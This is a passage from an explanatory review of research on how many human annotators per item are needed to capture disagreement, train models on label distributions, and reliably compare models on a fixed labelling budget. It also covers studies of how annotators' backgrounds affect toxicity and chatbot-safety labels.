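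Small panels are only one reason for these reversals. The new annotators also had different instructions and had passed an entry test that 40% of candidates failed. In addition, one of the five original SNLI labels came from the person who wrote the second sentence with a particular answer in mind. On one SNLI item, about whether a woman wearing headphones is listening to music, the original labels were three to two for "follows", but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither". If five people were drawn from a pool split 93 to 7, a majority would choose the rarer answer in about one panel in 300. If one of the five was the writer and intended that answer, this would happen in about one panel in 37.

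### Training models on smaller panels

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used ChaosNLI to ask how many annotators per item a model needs to learn how people disagree. Of the 3,113 items from SNLI and MNLI, Kohli set aside 467 for testing and trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 2,179. For each training item, the model received the label distribution of 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 annotators. Kohli repeated the training 25 times for each panel size, combining five starting points for the model with five random draws of labels. For comparison, Kohli also trained models on majority labels alone.

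Two measures compared the models' predictions on the test items with the votes of all 100 annotators. KL divergence measures how far a predicted distribution is from the human one. If h is the share of annotators who chose an answer and p is the probability the model gives it, then

KL = the sum of h × log(h/p) over all the answers

A perfect prediction scores 0. If annotators divide 62:25:13 and the model predicts 80:15:5, the score is 0.094.

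The other measure compares the model's uncertainty with human disagreement, using entropy for both. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 for a unanimous vote, 1.31 for a 62:25:13 split and 1.58 for an even three-way split. Kohli calculated the entropy of the model's prediction and of the human votes for every test item, then correlated the two. A high correlation means that the model tends to be less certain where people disagree more, so its uncertainty can help decide which cases to send to a human reviewer.

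| Training labels | KL divergence (lower is better) | Share of the gain | Entropy correlation | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 annotators | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

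Moving from majority labels to the distributions of all 100 annotators improved both KL divergence and entropy correlation. Ten annotators were enough to get most of the improvement in KL divergence, while entropy correlation needed 20 to 50. Kohli attributes the difference to the rarer answers. KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which can be estimated fairly well from a few votes. Entropy depends on the shares of all the answers, and a small panel often misses the less popular ones or overestimates their shares.

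Training on the full distribution of votes helped more than adding annotators. Models trained on the vote distributions of three annotators did better on both measures than models trained on the majority label of all 100. Neither keeping the distribution nor adding annotators helps much if a developer only wants to predict the majority label. In Kohli's main comparison, accuracy was 77.8% with the full distributions and 76.9% with majority labels, a difference that was not statistically significant.

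Kohli also tested label smoothing as a way to get the same benefit without paying for more votes. Label smoothing takes the same amount of probability from the majority label on every item and spreads it evenly over all the answers. It improved KL divergence to 0.175 at best, against 0.136 for real distributions in the same comparison. But it did not improve entropy correlation, because it gives the model no information about which items are contested.

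Kohli got better results from a different adjustment, which added a third of a vote to each of the three answers before calculating the shares, so that an answer with no votes was treated as rare rather than impossible. With ten annotators, this closed 99% of the gap in KL divergence and 87% of the gap in entropy correlation. Both figures come from one model starting point, but the adjustment needs no extra annotations and is worth trying for builders with small panels.

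The thresholds are less certain than the difference between the measures. Across the five starting points, models first captured 90% of the KL gain at 10 or 20 annotators and 90% of the entropy gain at 20 or 50. RoBERTa, a larger model, captured only 78% of its entropy gain at 20 annotators. Kohli used all 100 annotators' votes to decide when to stop training, even for models trained on votes from only three, so a project with small panels might do worse.

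The same order appeared in DICES-990, a set of 990 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by at least 58 annotators. With ten annotators, a model captured 96% of the KL gain and 83% of the entropy gain. The pattern therefore probably extends beyond sentence pairs, although Kohli calls the test exploratory because the datasets differ in several other ways.

### Many labels for few items, or the reverse

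Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the results don't show whether the money for extra annotators would have been better spent on more items. *More Labels or Cases?* (Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues, 2024) varied both the number of annotators and the number of items, using the 1,514 SNLI items in ChaosNLI.

They assumed that each item has one hidden true answer and that annotators choose among the three options with probabilities that depend on it. They estimated these probabilities from all the votes together. When the true answer was "contradicts", for example, annotators chose it only 66% of the time and chose "neither" 31% of the time. The estimates imply a border between each pair of answers. An item with 60 votes for "neither" and 40 for "contradicts" falls on the "contradicts" side, because an item whose true answer is "neither" would rarely get so many votes for "contradicts".

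Gruber and colleagues then redrew smaller datasets 50 times at each size and checked how much the borders moved. With 1,000 items, the borders were unstable at five labels per item, fairly stable at 25, and improved little beyond 50. With 100 labels per item, the borders still moved noticeably with 50 items, much less with 100, and hardly at all with 500. Labelling 1,000 items five times each and labelling 50 items 100 times each both require 5,000 judgements. The 50 items gave borders that varied but were close to the right place on average, while the 1,000 items gave unstable borders.

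Gruber and colleagues recommend collecting more labels per item before adding items. This suits their purpose of estimating eight numbers that describe how annotators confuse three answers. A few dozen items can be enough for that, but a model wouldn't learn much about language from so few, and a test that small wouldn't represent the range of cases. Their advice need not conflict with the 2014 study by Lin and others, which favoured more items with one label each, because that study concerned training data.

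The stability judgement is also based on looking at plots, and all the items were contested. On items where nearly everyone agrees, 25 labels would mostly repeat the first few.

### Do further annotators change the pattern of disagreement?

The plateaus suggest that, for averages over a dataset, adding annotators beyond about ten per item rarely changes the pattern of disagreement. This is less reliable for individual items and does not hold for rare views.

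*Achieving Expert-Level Annotation Quality with CrowdTruth*, an earlier study by Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, tested the claim most directly by measuring how much each new worker changed the pattern of votes on medical sentences. On average, the pattern was stable after ten workers. But the measure has to shrink as the panel grows, even if the votes are random. If each worker picks one answer, an eleventh vote can change any answer's share by at most about nine percentage points, and a hundredth by at most one. Small changes from one worker to the next can still add up over the next twenty. The study also had little data on larger panels, since only 54 of the 902 sentences had 15 or more workers.

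Better support comes from Kohli's models, which learned most of what they could about the distributions from ten annotators. Averages can look stable with much smaller panels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of whether pictures support or contradict sentences, had five votes on each of 225 items and reports that removing one vote per item left its overall measures of disagreement almost unchanged. Errors on individual items partly cancel in an average, so this stability doesn't mean that four or five votes describe any one item well.

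**Single items.** In Kohli's data, estimating the disagreement on a single item took more annotators than training a model did. When Kohli compared the labels directly, the entropy of three votes correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for twenty. On DICES-990, the KL divergence between a small panel's distribution and the full panel's fell from 0.34 with ten annotators to 0.08 with twenty. But a model trained on ten annotators' labels captured 96% of the gain on that dataset, and using twenty raised this only to 97%.

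This is probably because a model learns from hundreds or thousands of items at once, so the random errors in their labels partly cancel. But when a developer compares a model's prediction for one conversation with the votes of ten people, all the error in those ten votes affects the comparison. A panel that is large enough for training data can therefore be too small for a test set used to score predictions against label distributions.

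When annotators are closely split, the share choosing each label settles, but the majority label may not. For 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues recruited another 100 annotators. None had worked on the original collection, which avoids the overlap that inflates agreement for large panels in subsampling. The two panels' distributions were very similar, but their majority labels matched on only 86% of the MNLI items, compared with 94% for SNLI and 97% for αNLI. So even 100 annotators did not produce a repeatable majority on about one in seven contested MNLI items.

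*STABLEVAL* (2026) sketches a proof that if one vote decides an item's majority, removing annotators at random will sometimes flip the label and may change how the systems rank. The ranking changes only if the systems' scores are close enough for the flipped labels to matter.

**Rare minority views.** A result can also be misleadingly stable as annotators are added because none of them belongs to the group that would disagree. If 10% of a pool belongs to a group with its own view of an item, a randomly chosen panel of five includes nobody from that group 59% of the time, and a panel of twelve includes nobody from it 28% of the time. A 95% chance of including at least one member requires 29 annotators, and the same chance of including at least three requires 61.

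A simulation in *NUTMEG* (2025) shows the same problem in an estimation method. The simulated minority made up between 10% and 50% of the pool, each item had between 3 and 15 annotators, and a tenth of the labels were spam. The smaller the minority, the more annotators the method needed to recover its opinion. Because the simulation assigned annotators at random, some items with small panels had no minority votes. Combining the votes on such an item can't recover the minority's opinion, but a method can also use the group's votes on other items.

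Twelve annotators, the number Cabitza and colleagues recommend for two-way tasks, are therefore enough to estimate well how much a dataset's annotators disagree overall. They are too few to measure disagreement on a particular comment precisely, to settle a close vote, or to be confident of including anyone from a minority that makes up a tenth of the pool.

### The limits of a single pool

All these experiments measure how quickly small panels approach the opinion of a larger group recruited in the same way. The researchers had often removed people who disagreed too much. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski accepted only workers in five English-speaking countries, and excluded 14 whose ratings correlated poorly with other people's. Nie and colleagues mixed in test items on which more than 95% of earlier annotators had agreed, and blocked workers who matched the agreed answer less than 75% of the time.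 The CrowdTruth researchers removed workers who constantly disagreed with the others. These rules remove careless workers, but they may also exclude people who read the sentences differently.

Saturation can come sooner in a narrow pool because its members agree more often. If 95% of one group would call a comment toxic, three of its members will almost always match the group's majority, and someone running a subsampling study would conclude that three annotators are enough. If half the pool instead comes from a second group, in which only 30% would call the comment toxic, the combined pool splits 62.5% to 37.5%, and a panel needs about 40 annotators to match the pool's majority 95% of the time.

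To detect such a division, researchers need annotators from both groups and a record of who cast each vote. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, estimate that 20 annotators per item are usually enough to trace polarized votes to particular groups. ChaosNLI has 100 annotators per item, but its public release contains only the vote counts, so nobody can use it to test whether annotators' backgrounds explain their disagreements.

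## Simulations of model comparisons on a fixed budget

Developers often use a test set to find out which of two models is better. Suppose a developer can pay for 3,000 judgements. That buys one label for each of 3,000 comments, three for each of 1,000, or fifteen for each of 200. Having more annotators per comment makes each majority label more reliable, but it leaves money for fewer comments, so the result depends more on which comments happen to be in the test.

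### The case for one label per item

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that organisers with a large enough budget are most likely to pick the better of two models if they collect one label per item, which lets them label more items. The proof applies when the score is accuracy and the task has two options. Organisers draw items at random, collect an odd number of labels for each, and pick the model that matches more of the majority labels. The correct label is the one that most of the whole annotator pool would choose, and each annotator is assumed to give it independently with a probability above one half.

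Only the items on which the models disagree affect the result. Such an item counts +1 if its label matches the better model and −1 if it matches the worse one. Let p be the worse model's accuracy, ε the better model's lead and q the chance that a label is right. If the models and the annotators all make their mistakes independently, an item drawn at random counts

+1 with probability qε + p(1 − p − ε)

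−1 with probability (1 − q)ε + p(1 − p − ε)

and 0 otherwise. The average is (2q − 1)ε. Perfect labels would show the model's full lead, but labels that are right 80% of the time show only 0.6 of it, so a lead of two percentage points looks like 1.2.

A majority of three such annotators is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the factor from 0.6 to 0.792 and makes the visible lead 1.32 times as large. But spending the same money on single labels buys three times as many items. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so this makes a lead √3, or 1.73, times as easy to distinguish from luck. A majority of three enlarges the visible lead most when annotators are barely better than chance, and even then only by a factor of 1.5.

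In this setting, three labels on one comment are worth about 1.7 labels on separate comments, five are worth 2.2, and fifteen are worth 2.7. For two models that are right 80% and 82% of the time, a bell-curve approximation gives the following results on a budget of 3,000 judgements, with annotators who are right 80% of the time and a coin toss to settle ties:

| Annotators per item | Items | Accuracy of the majority label | Average lead in the test | Chance that the better model wins |
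|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 80% | 1.2 points | 88% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 90% | 1.6 points | 82% |
| 5 | 600 | 94% | 1.8 points | 78% |
| 15 | 200 | 99.6% | 2.0 points | 69% |

The square-root argument is not a proof, because it compares upper limits on the chance of a wrong result, and one limit may be looser than the other. Dorner and Hardt therefore used Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which that chance shrinks. If x, y and z are the probabilities of +1, −1 and 0, the chance of a wrong result shrinks roughly in proportion to (2√(xy) + z)^N. They showed that it shrinks fastest per judgement paid for when each item gets one label. In the example above, the rate is 1.7 times as high with one label per item as with three.

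The proof covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for small ones too. They calculated the probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, some with as few as one item, and found no exceptions other than those they attributed to rounding errors. They also calculated how many models a benchmark can reliably compare. For example, if annotators and ordinary models are right 75% of the time, 1,500 items with one label each are enough to pick out a model that is ten points better from among more than a dozen others, with at most a 5% chance of error.

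The size of one model's lead over the other usually matters more than how the budget is split. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the standard rule for tests in which people choose between two models' outputs. The number of judgements needed grows in proportion to 1/δ², where δ is the distance between the preference rate and 50%. Detecting a 52.5% preference therefore takes about four times as many judgements as detecting a 55% preference.

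### Where single labels fail

Dorner and Hardt name three situations in which several labels per item may be better. One is when the developer needs to know a model's accuracy, not just its rank. Single labels understate accuracy because some of them are wrong. With labels that are right 80% of the time, the models in the example would still rank in the correct order, but they would score about 68% and 69% instead of 80% and 82%.

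The proof doesn't apply when items cost money or are scarce, because it assumes that unlabelled items are practically free. A hospital with only 400 suitable scans, for example, can't label more scans by using fewer annotators on each.

Labels may also be less accurate on the items where the better model is right than on those where the worse model is right. Dorner and Hardt expect the opposite in most tests, since a good model tends to fail on the hardest items, which confuse annotators too. But if the worse model trained on part of the test set, it may have learned the annotators' mistakes and may get credit for repeating them. A similar condition limits how unevenly item difficulty can vary between the two groups.

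The condition could also fail if the better model's lead comes from contested items. Suppose that a better toxicity filter is right and a worse one is wrong on 11% of comments, and that annotators split 60:40 on those comments. The worse filter is right and the better one is wrong on another 9%, where annotators split 90:10. With one label per comment, the worse filter leads by five points on average, and a larger test set makes this wrong result more certain. With fifteen annotators per comment, the worse filter still leads by almost three points. The better filter takes the lead only with more than 40. This case could become more common as models improve and the easy items stop separating them.

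The proof also does not cover tasks with three or more options, which Dorner and Hardt call a challenging open problem. They do not dispute that several labels per item help organisers understand disagreement. They advise first collecting several labels per item for a small sample, using these to improve the instructions and the choice of annotators, and then collecting one label per item for the full test set.

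*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) made an earlier case for repeated labels in training data. According to Dorner and Hardt's summary, it found that many labels per item beat single labels on more items for certain decision-tree programs when the labels were very noisy. Its abstract adds that labelling everything several times can bring a considerable advantage when unlabelled items cost something to process, and that choosing which items to relabel is generally better still. Dorner and Hardt also cite a 2021 study by Chen and others, which found that single labels on more items worked better for language models with realistic amounts of label error. Neither result settles the question for test sets, because no model is trained on those labels and errors that affect both models equally tend to cancel out.

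More recent simulations also show the value of adding items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test for deciding whether an AI judge can replace human annotators. With three annotators per item, the better of two simulated models passed 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. Going from 100 to 200 items also doubled the cost, so this does not show that spending the same money on more annotators per item would have helped less.

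### A simulation in which the better model is known

Accuracy ignores everything about a panel's votes except which label came first. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues compared it with scores that use the whole label distribution. No dataset has enough labels to try every split of every budget, so they built a simulator that generates both the annotators' labels and the models' answers. It works in four steps:

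1. For each item, the simulator draws a set of probabilities, β, with one probability for each option. The draw comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that add up to 1. One comment might get 80% toxic and 20% not toxic, and the next 55% and 45%.
2. It draws K human labels for the item from β.
3. Model A also draws K answers from β, so it is a perfect imitation of the annotator pool.
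4. Model B draws K answers from γ = (1 − ε)β + ερ, where ρ is a random set of probabilities and ε is the proportion of noise. If ε is 0.3, β gives "toxic" 80% and ρ gives it 50%, then Model B answers "toxic" 71% of the time.

Here ε is an amount of noise, whereas in Dorner and Hardt's formulas it is a lead in accuracy.

Model A is better by design, so the simulation measures how often a test would detect a real difference. For comparison, the researchers simulated the null hypothesis, in which the models are equally good, by mixing both models' answers and dividing them at random. The p-value is the share of these mixed comparisons that produce a lead at least as large as Model A's. They counted a comparison as significant if p was at most 0.05.

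Pandita and colleagues fitted the Dirichlet distribution to five sets of real labels. Three concern toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-350) and offensive language as judged in 21 countries (D3CODE). The other two, JobsQ1 and JobsQ3, come from questions about tweets on employment. The researchers also created artificial distributions with two to twelve options. They tried nine budgets from 100 to 50,000 judgements, panels of 1 to 500 annotators and four noise levels from 0.1 to 0.4.

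### Four ways to score the same answers

For one item, let g be the share of annotators who chose an option and a the share of the model's answers that chose it. The four metrics are

- accuracy, the share of items on which the model's most common answer is also the annotators' most common label;
- total variation, the sum of |a − g| over all the options, averaged over the items;
- wins, the share of items on which one model has a smaller total variation than the other;
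- KL divergence, which Kohli also used to compare a model's distribution with the annotators', averaged over the items.

Suppose annotators split 60:40 on the comment about voting, while Model A's responses split 70:30 and Model B's split 90:10. Both models chose "toxic" most often, so they get equal credit for accuracy. Total variation is 0.2 for Model A and 0.6 for Model B, and KL divergence is 0.02 for Model A and 0.31 for Model B. Lower is better on both measures, so Model A wins the item on each.

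The table below gives the smallest of the nine budgets at which each metric detected Model B's defect when ε was 0.3. The number in brackets is how many annotators per item produced the lowest p-value at that budget.

| Dataset | Options | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (200) |
| DICES-350 | 3 | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (20) | 1,000 (300) |
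| D3CODE | 2 | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 2,500 (60) | 1,000 (100) |
| JobsQ1 | 5 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) | 250 (1) |
| JobsQ3 | 12 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 500 (80) | 500 (500) |

The numbers in brackets show how many annotators per item worked best, not the minimum needed. A toxicity test scored by total variation did best with 120 annotators per comment, but smaller panels may also have reached significance on the same budget.

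### Why accuracy favours items

One or two annotators per item were best for accuracy on four of the five datasets, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt. On simulated toxicity data with a budget of 2,500 judgements, Model A scored higher than Model B in 86% of runs with one annotator per comment, 65% with ten and 41% with a hundred. With a hundred annotators per comment, the budget covers only 25 comments, and the two models must often have tied on so few.

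Pandita and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger panels can narrow the gap between the models. In their simulator, K is also the number of answers that each model gives. On an item where Model A says "toxic" 80% of the time and Model B 71%, a single answer from Model A matches a single annotator 68% of the time, compared with 63% for Model B. With a hundred answers each, "toxic" is almost always the most common answer from both models and from the annotators, so the difference disappears. This can only be part of the explanation, because the measured gap in accuracy generally grew with K, so the loss of items probably matters more. A developer who takes one answer per item from each model would not see this effect.

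JobsQ3 is the exception, probably because it has twelve options. When annotators split among many options, a single label often misses the most popular one. The made-up distributions show the same trend. Where one option was more popular than the rest, the best K for accuracy was 1 with two options, 2 with three, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. These results support Dorner and Hardt's suspicion that repeated labels might be worthwhile when annotators choose among several options.

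### Why label distributions favour annotators

Total variation usually worked best with far larger panels, because even a perfect model scores badly against a small one. If the pool splits 60:40 on a comment, the share of "toxic" labels from five annotators typically differs by 31 percentage points from the share in five answers from Model A. That much random error makes a real defect of a few points in Model B hard to detect. With 120 annotators and 120 answers, the typical difference falls to 6 points.

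However, moderately large panels did not always help. In the runs with 2,500 judgements on toxicity data, total variation favoured Model A 86% of the time with one annotator per comment, 77% with ten or twenty-five, 82% with a hundred and 87% with 250. With one annotator, total variation only records whether the model's answer matched, so it behaves like accuracy and benefits from 2,500 different comments. With ten annotators, the same budget covered only 250 comments, and ten judgements were still too few to measure each comment's distribution well. A panel of twelve, the size Cabitza and colleagues recommend, would have been close to the worst choice here.

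The best panel size also depends on how reliability is measured. Besides p-values, Pandita and colleagues calculated confidence intervals, which show how precisely a test measures the gap between the models. For total variation on the five real datasets, one to eight annotators per item gave the narrowest intervals, while 40 to 240 gave the lowest p-values at the same budgets.

The largest panels in the table also leave very few items. With 120 annotators per item, a budget of 1,000 judgements covers about eight comments. The total variation result for JobsQ3 uses 240 annotators per item and a budget of 250 judgements, which covers only one tweet. So few items can work in the simulator because it adds the same kind of noise to every item, so any item can reveal the defect. A real filter might handle insults well but fail on sarcasm, and eight comments could easily include no sarcasm. The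 simulations support using larger panels to measure distributions, but they are weak evidence for shrinking a test set to a handful of items.

### What "more than ten" refers to

Korn and Welty summarised these results on Google Research's website in March 2026, writing in the heading that the standard of three to five annotators "is not enough". They wrote that practitioners "often need more than 10 raters per item", but advised developers who care about the majority vote to add items instead of annotators.

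Both statements fit the table. Using more than ten annotators per item was best in 13 of its 20 combinations of dataset and metric, including all five for total variation but only one of the five for accuracy. The abstract of *Forest vs Tree* makes the narrower claim that the smallest budget that worked for a dataset almost always came with more than ten annotators per item. That comparison uses whichever metric needs the fewest judgements for each dataset, and total variation needed the fewest, or tied for the fewest, every time.

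Press coverage lost some of this detail. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* opens its list of key points with "at least ten are needed", although the article later explains that majority votes need many items with few annotators each.

Pandita and colleagues published the paper in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026 with the same claim and abstract as the preprint. That July, *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) reprinted the results for the five real datasets without changes.

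In the table, total variation detected the defect in the toxicity data with 1,000 judgements, while accuracy needed 2,500. However, the two metrics measure different things, so the choice between them should depend on how the model will be used. If a filter has to either remove a comment or leave it up, its users care how often it decides correctly. A model that gives "toxic" 90% when only 60% of annotators chose that label makes the same decision as one that gives it 60%. Total variation is the better choice when someone uses the predicted shares themselves, for instance to send contested comments to a human reviewer.

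### Ratings on a scale

Many annotators give a score instead of choosing a category. Homan and colleagues simulated such ratings for seven datasets, most of them about offensive or abusive language. For each item, their simulator draws an average rating and a spread, then draws K ratings around that average. Model A uses the same average as the annotators. For Model B, the simulator shifts that average on each item by a random amount between −ε and ε, on a scale from 0 to 1.

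In the simulations, 5 to 10 ratings per item were not enough for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, comparisons between models needed at least 25 annotators per item to reach significance on mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating and the annotators' mean rating. That is 25,000 judgements, far more than most test sets contain.

The reason is the same as for total variation. If individual ratings have a spread of 0.2, the mean of five annotators and the mean of five answers from a perfect model typically differ by about 0.13, which hides a shift of 0.05. With a hundred of each, the typical difference falls to about 0.03, so the shift becomes visible.

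The budgets rose steeply as the models became more alike. The table gives the smallest budget that reached significance on mean absolute error for four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Shifts up to 0.2 | Shifts up to 0.1 | Shifts up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity comments | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Tweets on US politics and COVID-19 | 2,500 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 2,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
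| Hate speech about Brexit | 10,000 | 100,000 | None |

An earlier workshop paper, *How Many Raters Do You Need?*, found that close comparisons require more annotators than are typical today. For shifts of up to 0.1, 100 annotators per item gave the lowest p-values on six of the seven datasets. On the seventh, a large collection of hate speech ratings, ten annotators per item gave the lowest p-values.

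Even these budgets do not guarantee that a test will detect the difference. Homan and colleagues averaged p-values over thousands of simulated tests. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.05 means that about one test in four would miss the difference.

Homan and colleagues found that wins benefit more from extra items than mean absolute error does. Once one model is clearly closer to the annotators on an item, small changes in the averages don't alter which model wins. They conclude that comparing models by wins requires more items and fewer annotators, but their results support this mainly for large differences. The best panels for wins had between 1 and 50 annotators for shifts of up to 0.2, but again had 100 on six of the seven datasets for shifts of up to 0.1.

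The choice of statistical test also affects how much a developer benefits from extra annotators. Common tests, such as the t-test, average the ratings for each item and then ignore how much they varied. Homan and colleagues instead resampled both the items and the individual ratings. In their toxicity simulations, this method reached a 90% chance of detecting the difference between models with less data than the common tests.

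The evidence for panels of 100 comes from extrapolation. Most of the seven datasets have between three and six ratings per item, too few to show how a hundred people would rate a comment. Homan and colleagues assumed a bell curve for each item and chose the other distributions by comparing them with the data by eye. If people split into two groups over a comment, as they did over some of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's sentence pairs, a single bell curve describes their ratings badly.

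### Annotators who label many items

In all the simulations so far, every label comes from a new, anonymous annotator, so they leave out the bias that arises when a small team labels everything. Adding items does not cancel that bias. If the same five people label every comment, their habits affect a test of 10,000 comments as much as a test of 100.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of this. They drew items and labels at random from real datasets instead of fitting a distribution, and made Model B worse by changing a fraction ε of its answers at random. They ran one version that ignored who had given each label and another that kept track. For DICES-350, where all 123 annotators rated every conversation, they drew whole annotators and used their labels on every item. For the toxicity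 data, they drew batches of comments that the same people had labelled.

The table shows the smallest budget at which the comparison reached significance when ε was 0.3, with the best number of annotators per item in brackets. "Distribution error" is the average difference between a model's label shares and the annotators' label shares.

| Dataset and metric | Ignoring who labelled what | Tracking annotators |
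|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxicity, distribution error | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| DICES-350, accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| DICES-350, distribution error | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |

On the toxicity data, accuracy needed five times as many judgements to reach significance when the simulation tracked annotators. On DICES-350 it needed the same number, but the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. A smaller defect (ε = 0.2) was much harder to detect. On DICES-350, accuracy then needed 25,000 judgements to reach significance when the simulation ignored annotators, and did not reach it even with 50,000 when the simulation tracked them.

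These results also weaken the finding that accuracy requires only one or two annotators per item. In the version that ignored who labelled what, the best panels for accuracy had 40 annotators on DICES-350 and 100 on D3CODE, compared with 1 and 2 in *Forest vs Tree*. That version left out annotators' habits, so the change must come from using real labels instead of a fitted distribution, from the different way of adding noise, or from both.

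The D3CODE result does not contradict Dorner and Hardt's proof, even though the task has two options. The proof deals with models that give one answer per item, while these simulated models give K answers per item and have their own majority vote. A developer who compares ordinary classifiers by accuracy is closer to the proof's setting.

The results for the toxicity data also need caution because each comment has only five real labels, so a simulated panel of twenty repeats the same five people's answers. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES-350 down to five annotators, its results came to resemble those for the toxicity data. Small panels may therefore have looked best for toxicity partly because so few people labelled each comment. The researchers call this kind of oversampling a poor substitute for a very large annotation project.

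### What the simulated models leave out

*Forest vs Tree* and the two papers on ratings and annotators' habits share most of their authors and a basic design. In each, Model A is a perfect copy of the annotators, and Model B is a copy with random noise. Real models often make systematic mistakes, such as failing to recognize a dialect or giving too much weight to swear words. Pandita and colleagues call the lack of other kinds of noise an important gap in their work.

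Their simulator also leaves out models that report probabilities directly. A filter that outputs "70% toxic" has no sampling error, so only the annotators' votes add random error to the comparison. On a given item, half as many annotators would then give the same precision. The very large panels in the results for total variation and KL divergence may therefore be larger than necessary for such models.

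Nobody has yet checked the predictions by collecting new labels. A direct check would need several datasets with more annotators per item than the simulator recommends, and Pandita and colleagues wrote that this was beyond their laboratory's budget. Pandita and Homan still listed this check as future work in July 2026.

None of these simulations divides the annotators into groups, and Homan and colleagues warn that their method does not detect an annotator pool that is unrepresentative of the population.

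## Comparing groups of annotators: do backgrounds change the labels?

To find out whether a more varied pool would produce different labels, researchers have asked people from different groups to label the same items.

### Two arguments for a varied pool

One argument is that people from different backgrounds notice different things. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, point out that no annotator can know all the ways language hurts different communities. A phrase that looks harmless to outsiders may be a familiar insult to the people it targets. Harmless language can also be mistaken for abuse. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter, was more likely to mark harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, add that demographic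 traits are stand-ins for social experiences, which are hard to measure directly.

The other argument, made by Goyal and colleagues, is that the likely targets of toxic comments should "determine the ground truth" for the filters meant to protect them.

These arguments call for somewhat different pools of annotators. Anyone who knows a slur can catch it, including a trained outsider, as long as the majority vote doesn't discard that person's label. But if the aim is to give affected people a say, an outsider can't replace them, and the organisers must also decide how much weight each group gets, which comparing labels can't settle. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, explicitly decline to treat one culture's labels as more correct than another's.

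### Annotators who share the identity a comment mentions

Goyal and colleagues had a recruitment company assemble three pools of people aged 18 to 35 in the United States: African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African American people, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

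The table shows the odds that the control pool applied a label, divided by the odds for each other pool, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio below 1 means the control pool applied the label less often.

| Label | Control pool against LGBTQ pool | Control pool against African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 (0.939–0.976) | 0.986 (0.968–1.004) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 (0.886–0.925) | 0.942 (0.923–0.962) |
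| Insult | 0.930 (0.912–0.948) | 1.066 (1.046–1.086) |
| Profanity | 0.957 (0.932–0.982) | 0.954 (0.930–0.978) |
| Threat | 0.820 (0.784–0.858) | 0.714 (0.684–0.745) |

Nearly all these differences are statistically significant, but most are small. If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, a ratio of 0.957 would mean that the control pool called 19.3% toxic. The largest gap is for threats. If African American annotators saw threats in 5% of comments, the control pool would see threats in 3.6%. But African American annotators were less likely than the control pool to call a comment an insult.

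The ratios may understate the effect of a shared identity because they average over all the comments, including those that mention another group or none. But the intervals may be too narrow. They reflect 382,500 ratings, which came from only hundreds of people, so the results also depend on whom the company recruited.

On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity ratings of the control pool and one of the other pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Chance could explain many of these gaps, because each average came from five people. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two panels of five from the same pool would differ by at least one point in more than 10% of cases. The gaps also went in both directions about equally often, as chance gaps would. Comments mentioning an identity made up 71% of those with large gaps and about half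 of those with no gap, which suggests that content played some part.

### Chatbot safety and combinations of traits

The two DICES datasets have far more annotators per item. In DICES-350, the same 123 people in the United States rated the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations, in which users had tried to provoke the chatbot. In DICES-990, about 73 people rated each of the 990 conversations, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. Aroyo and colleagues counted an annotator's overall verdict as "unsafe" if the annotator answered yes to any question about harm, bias, misinformation or similar problems.

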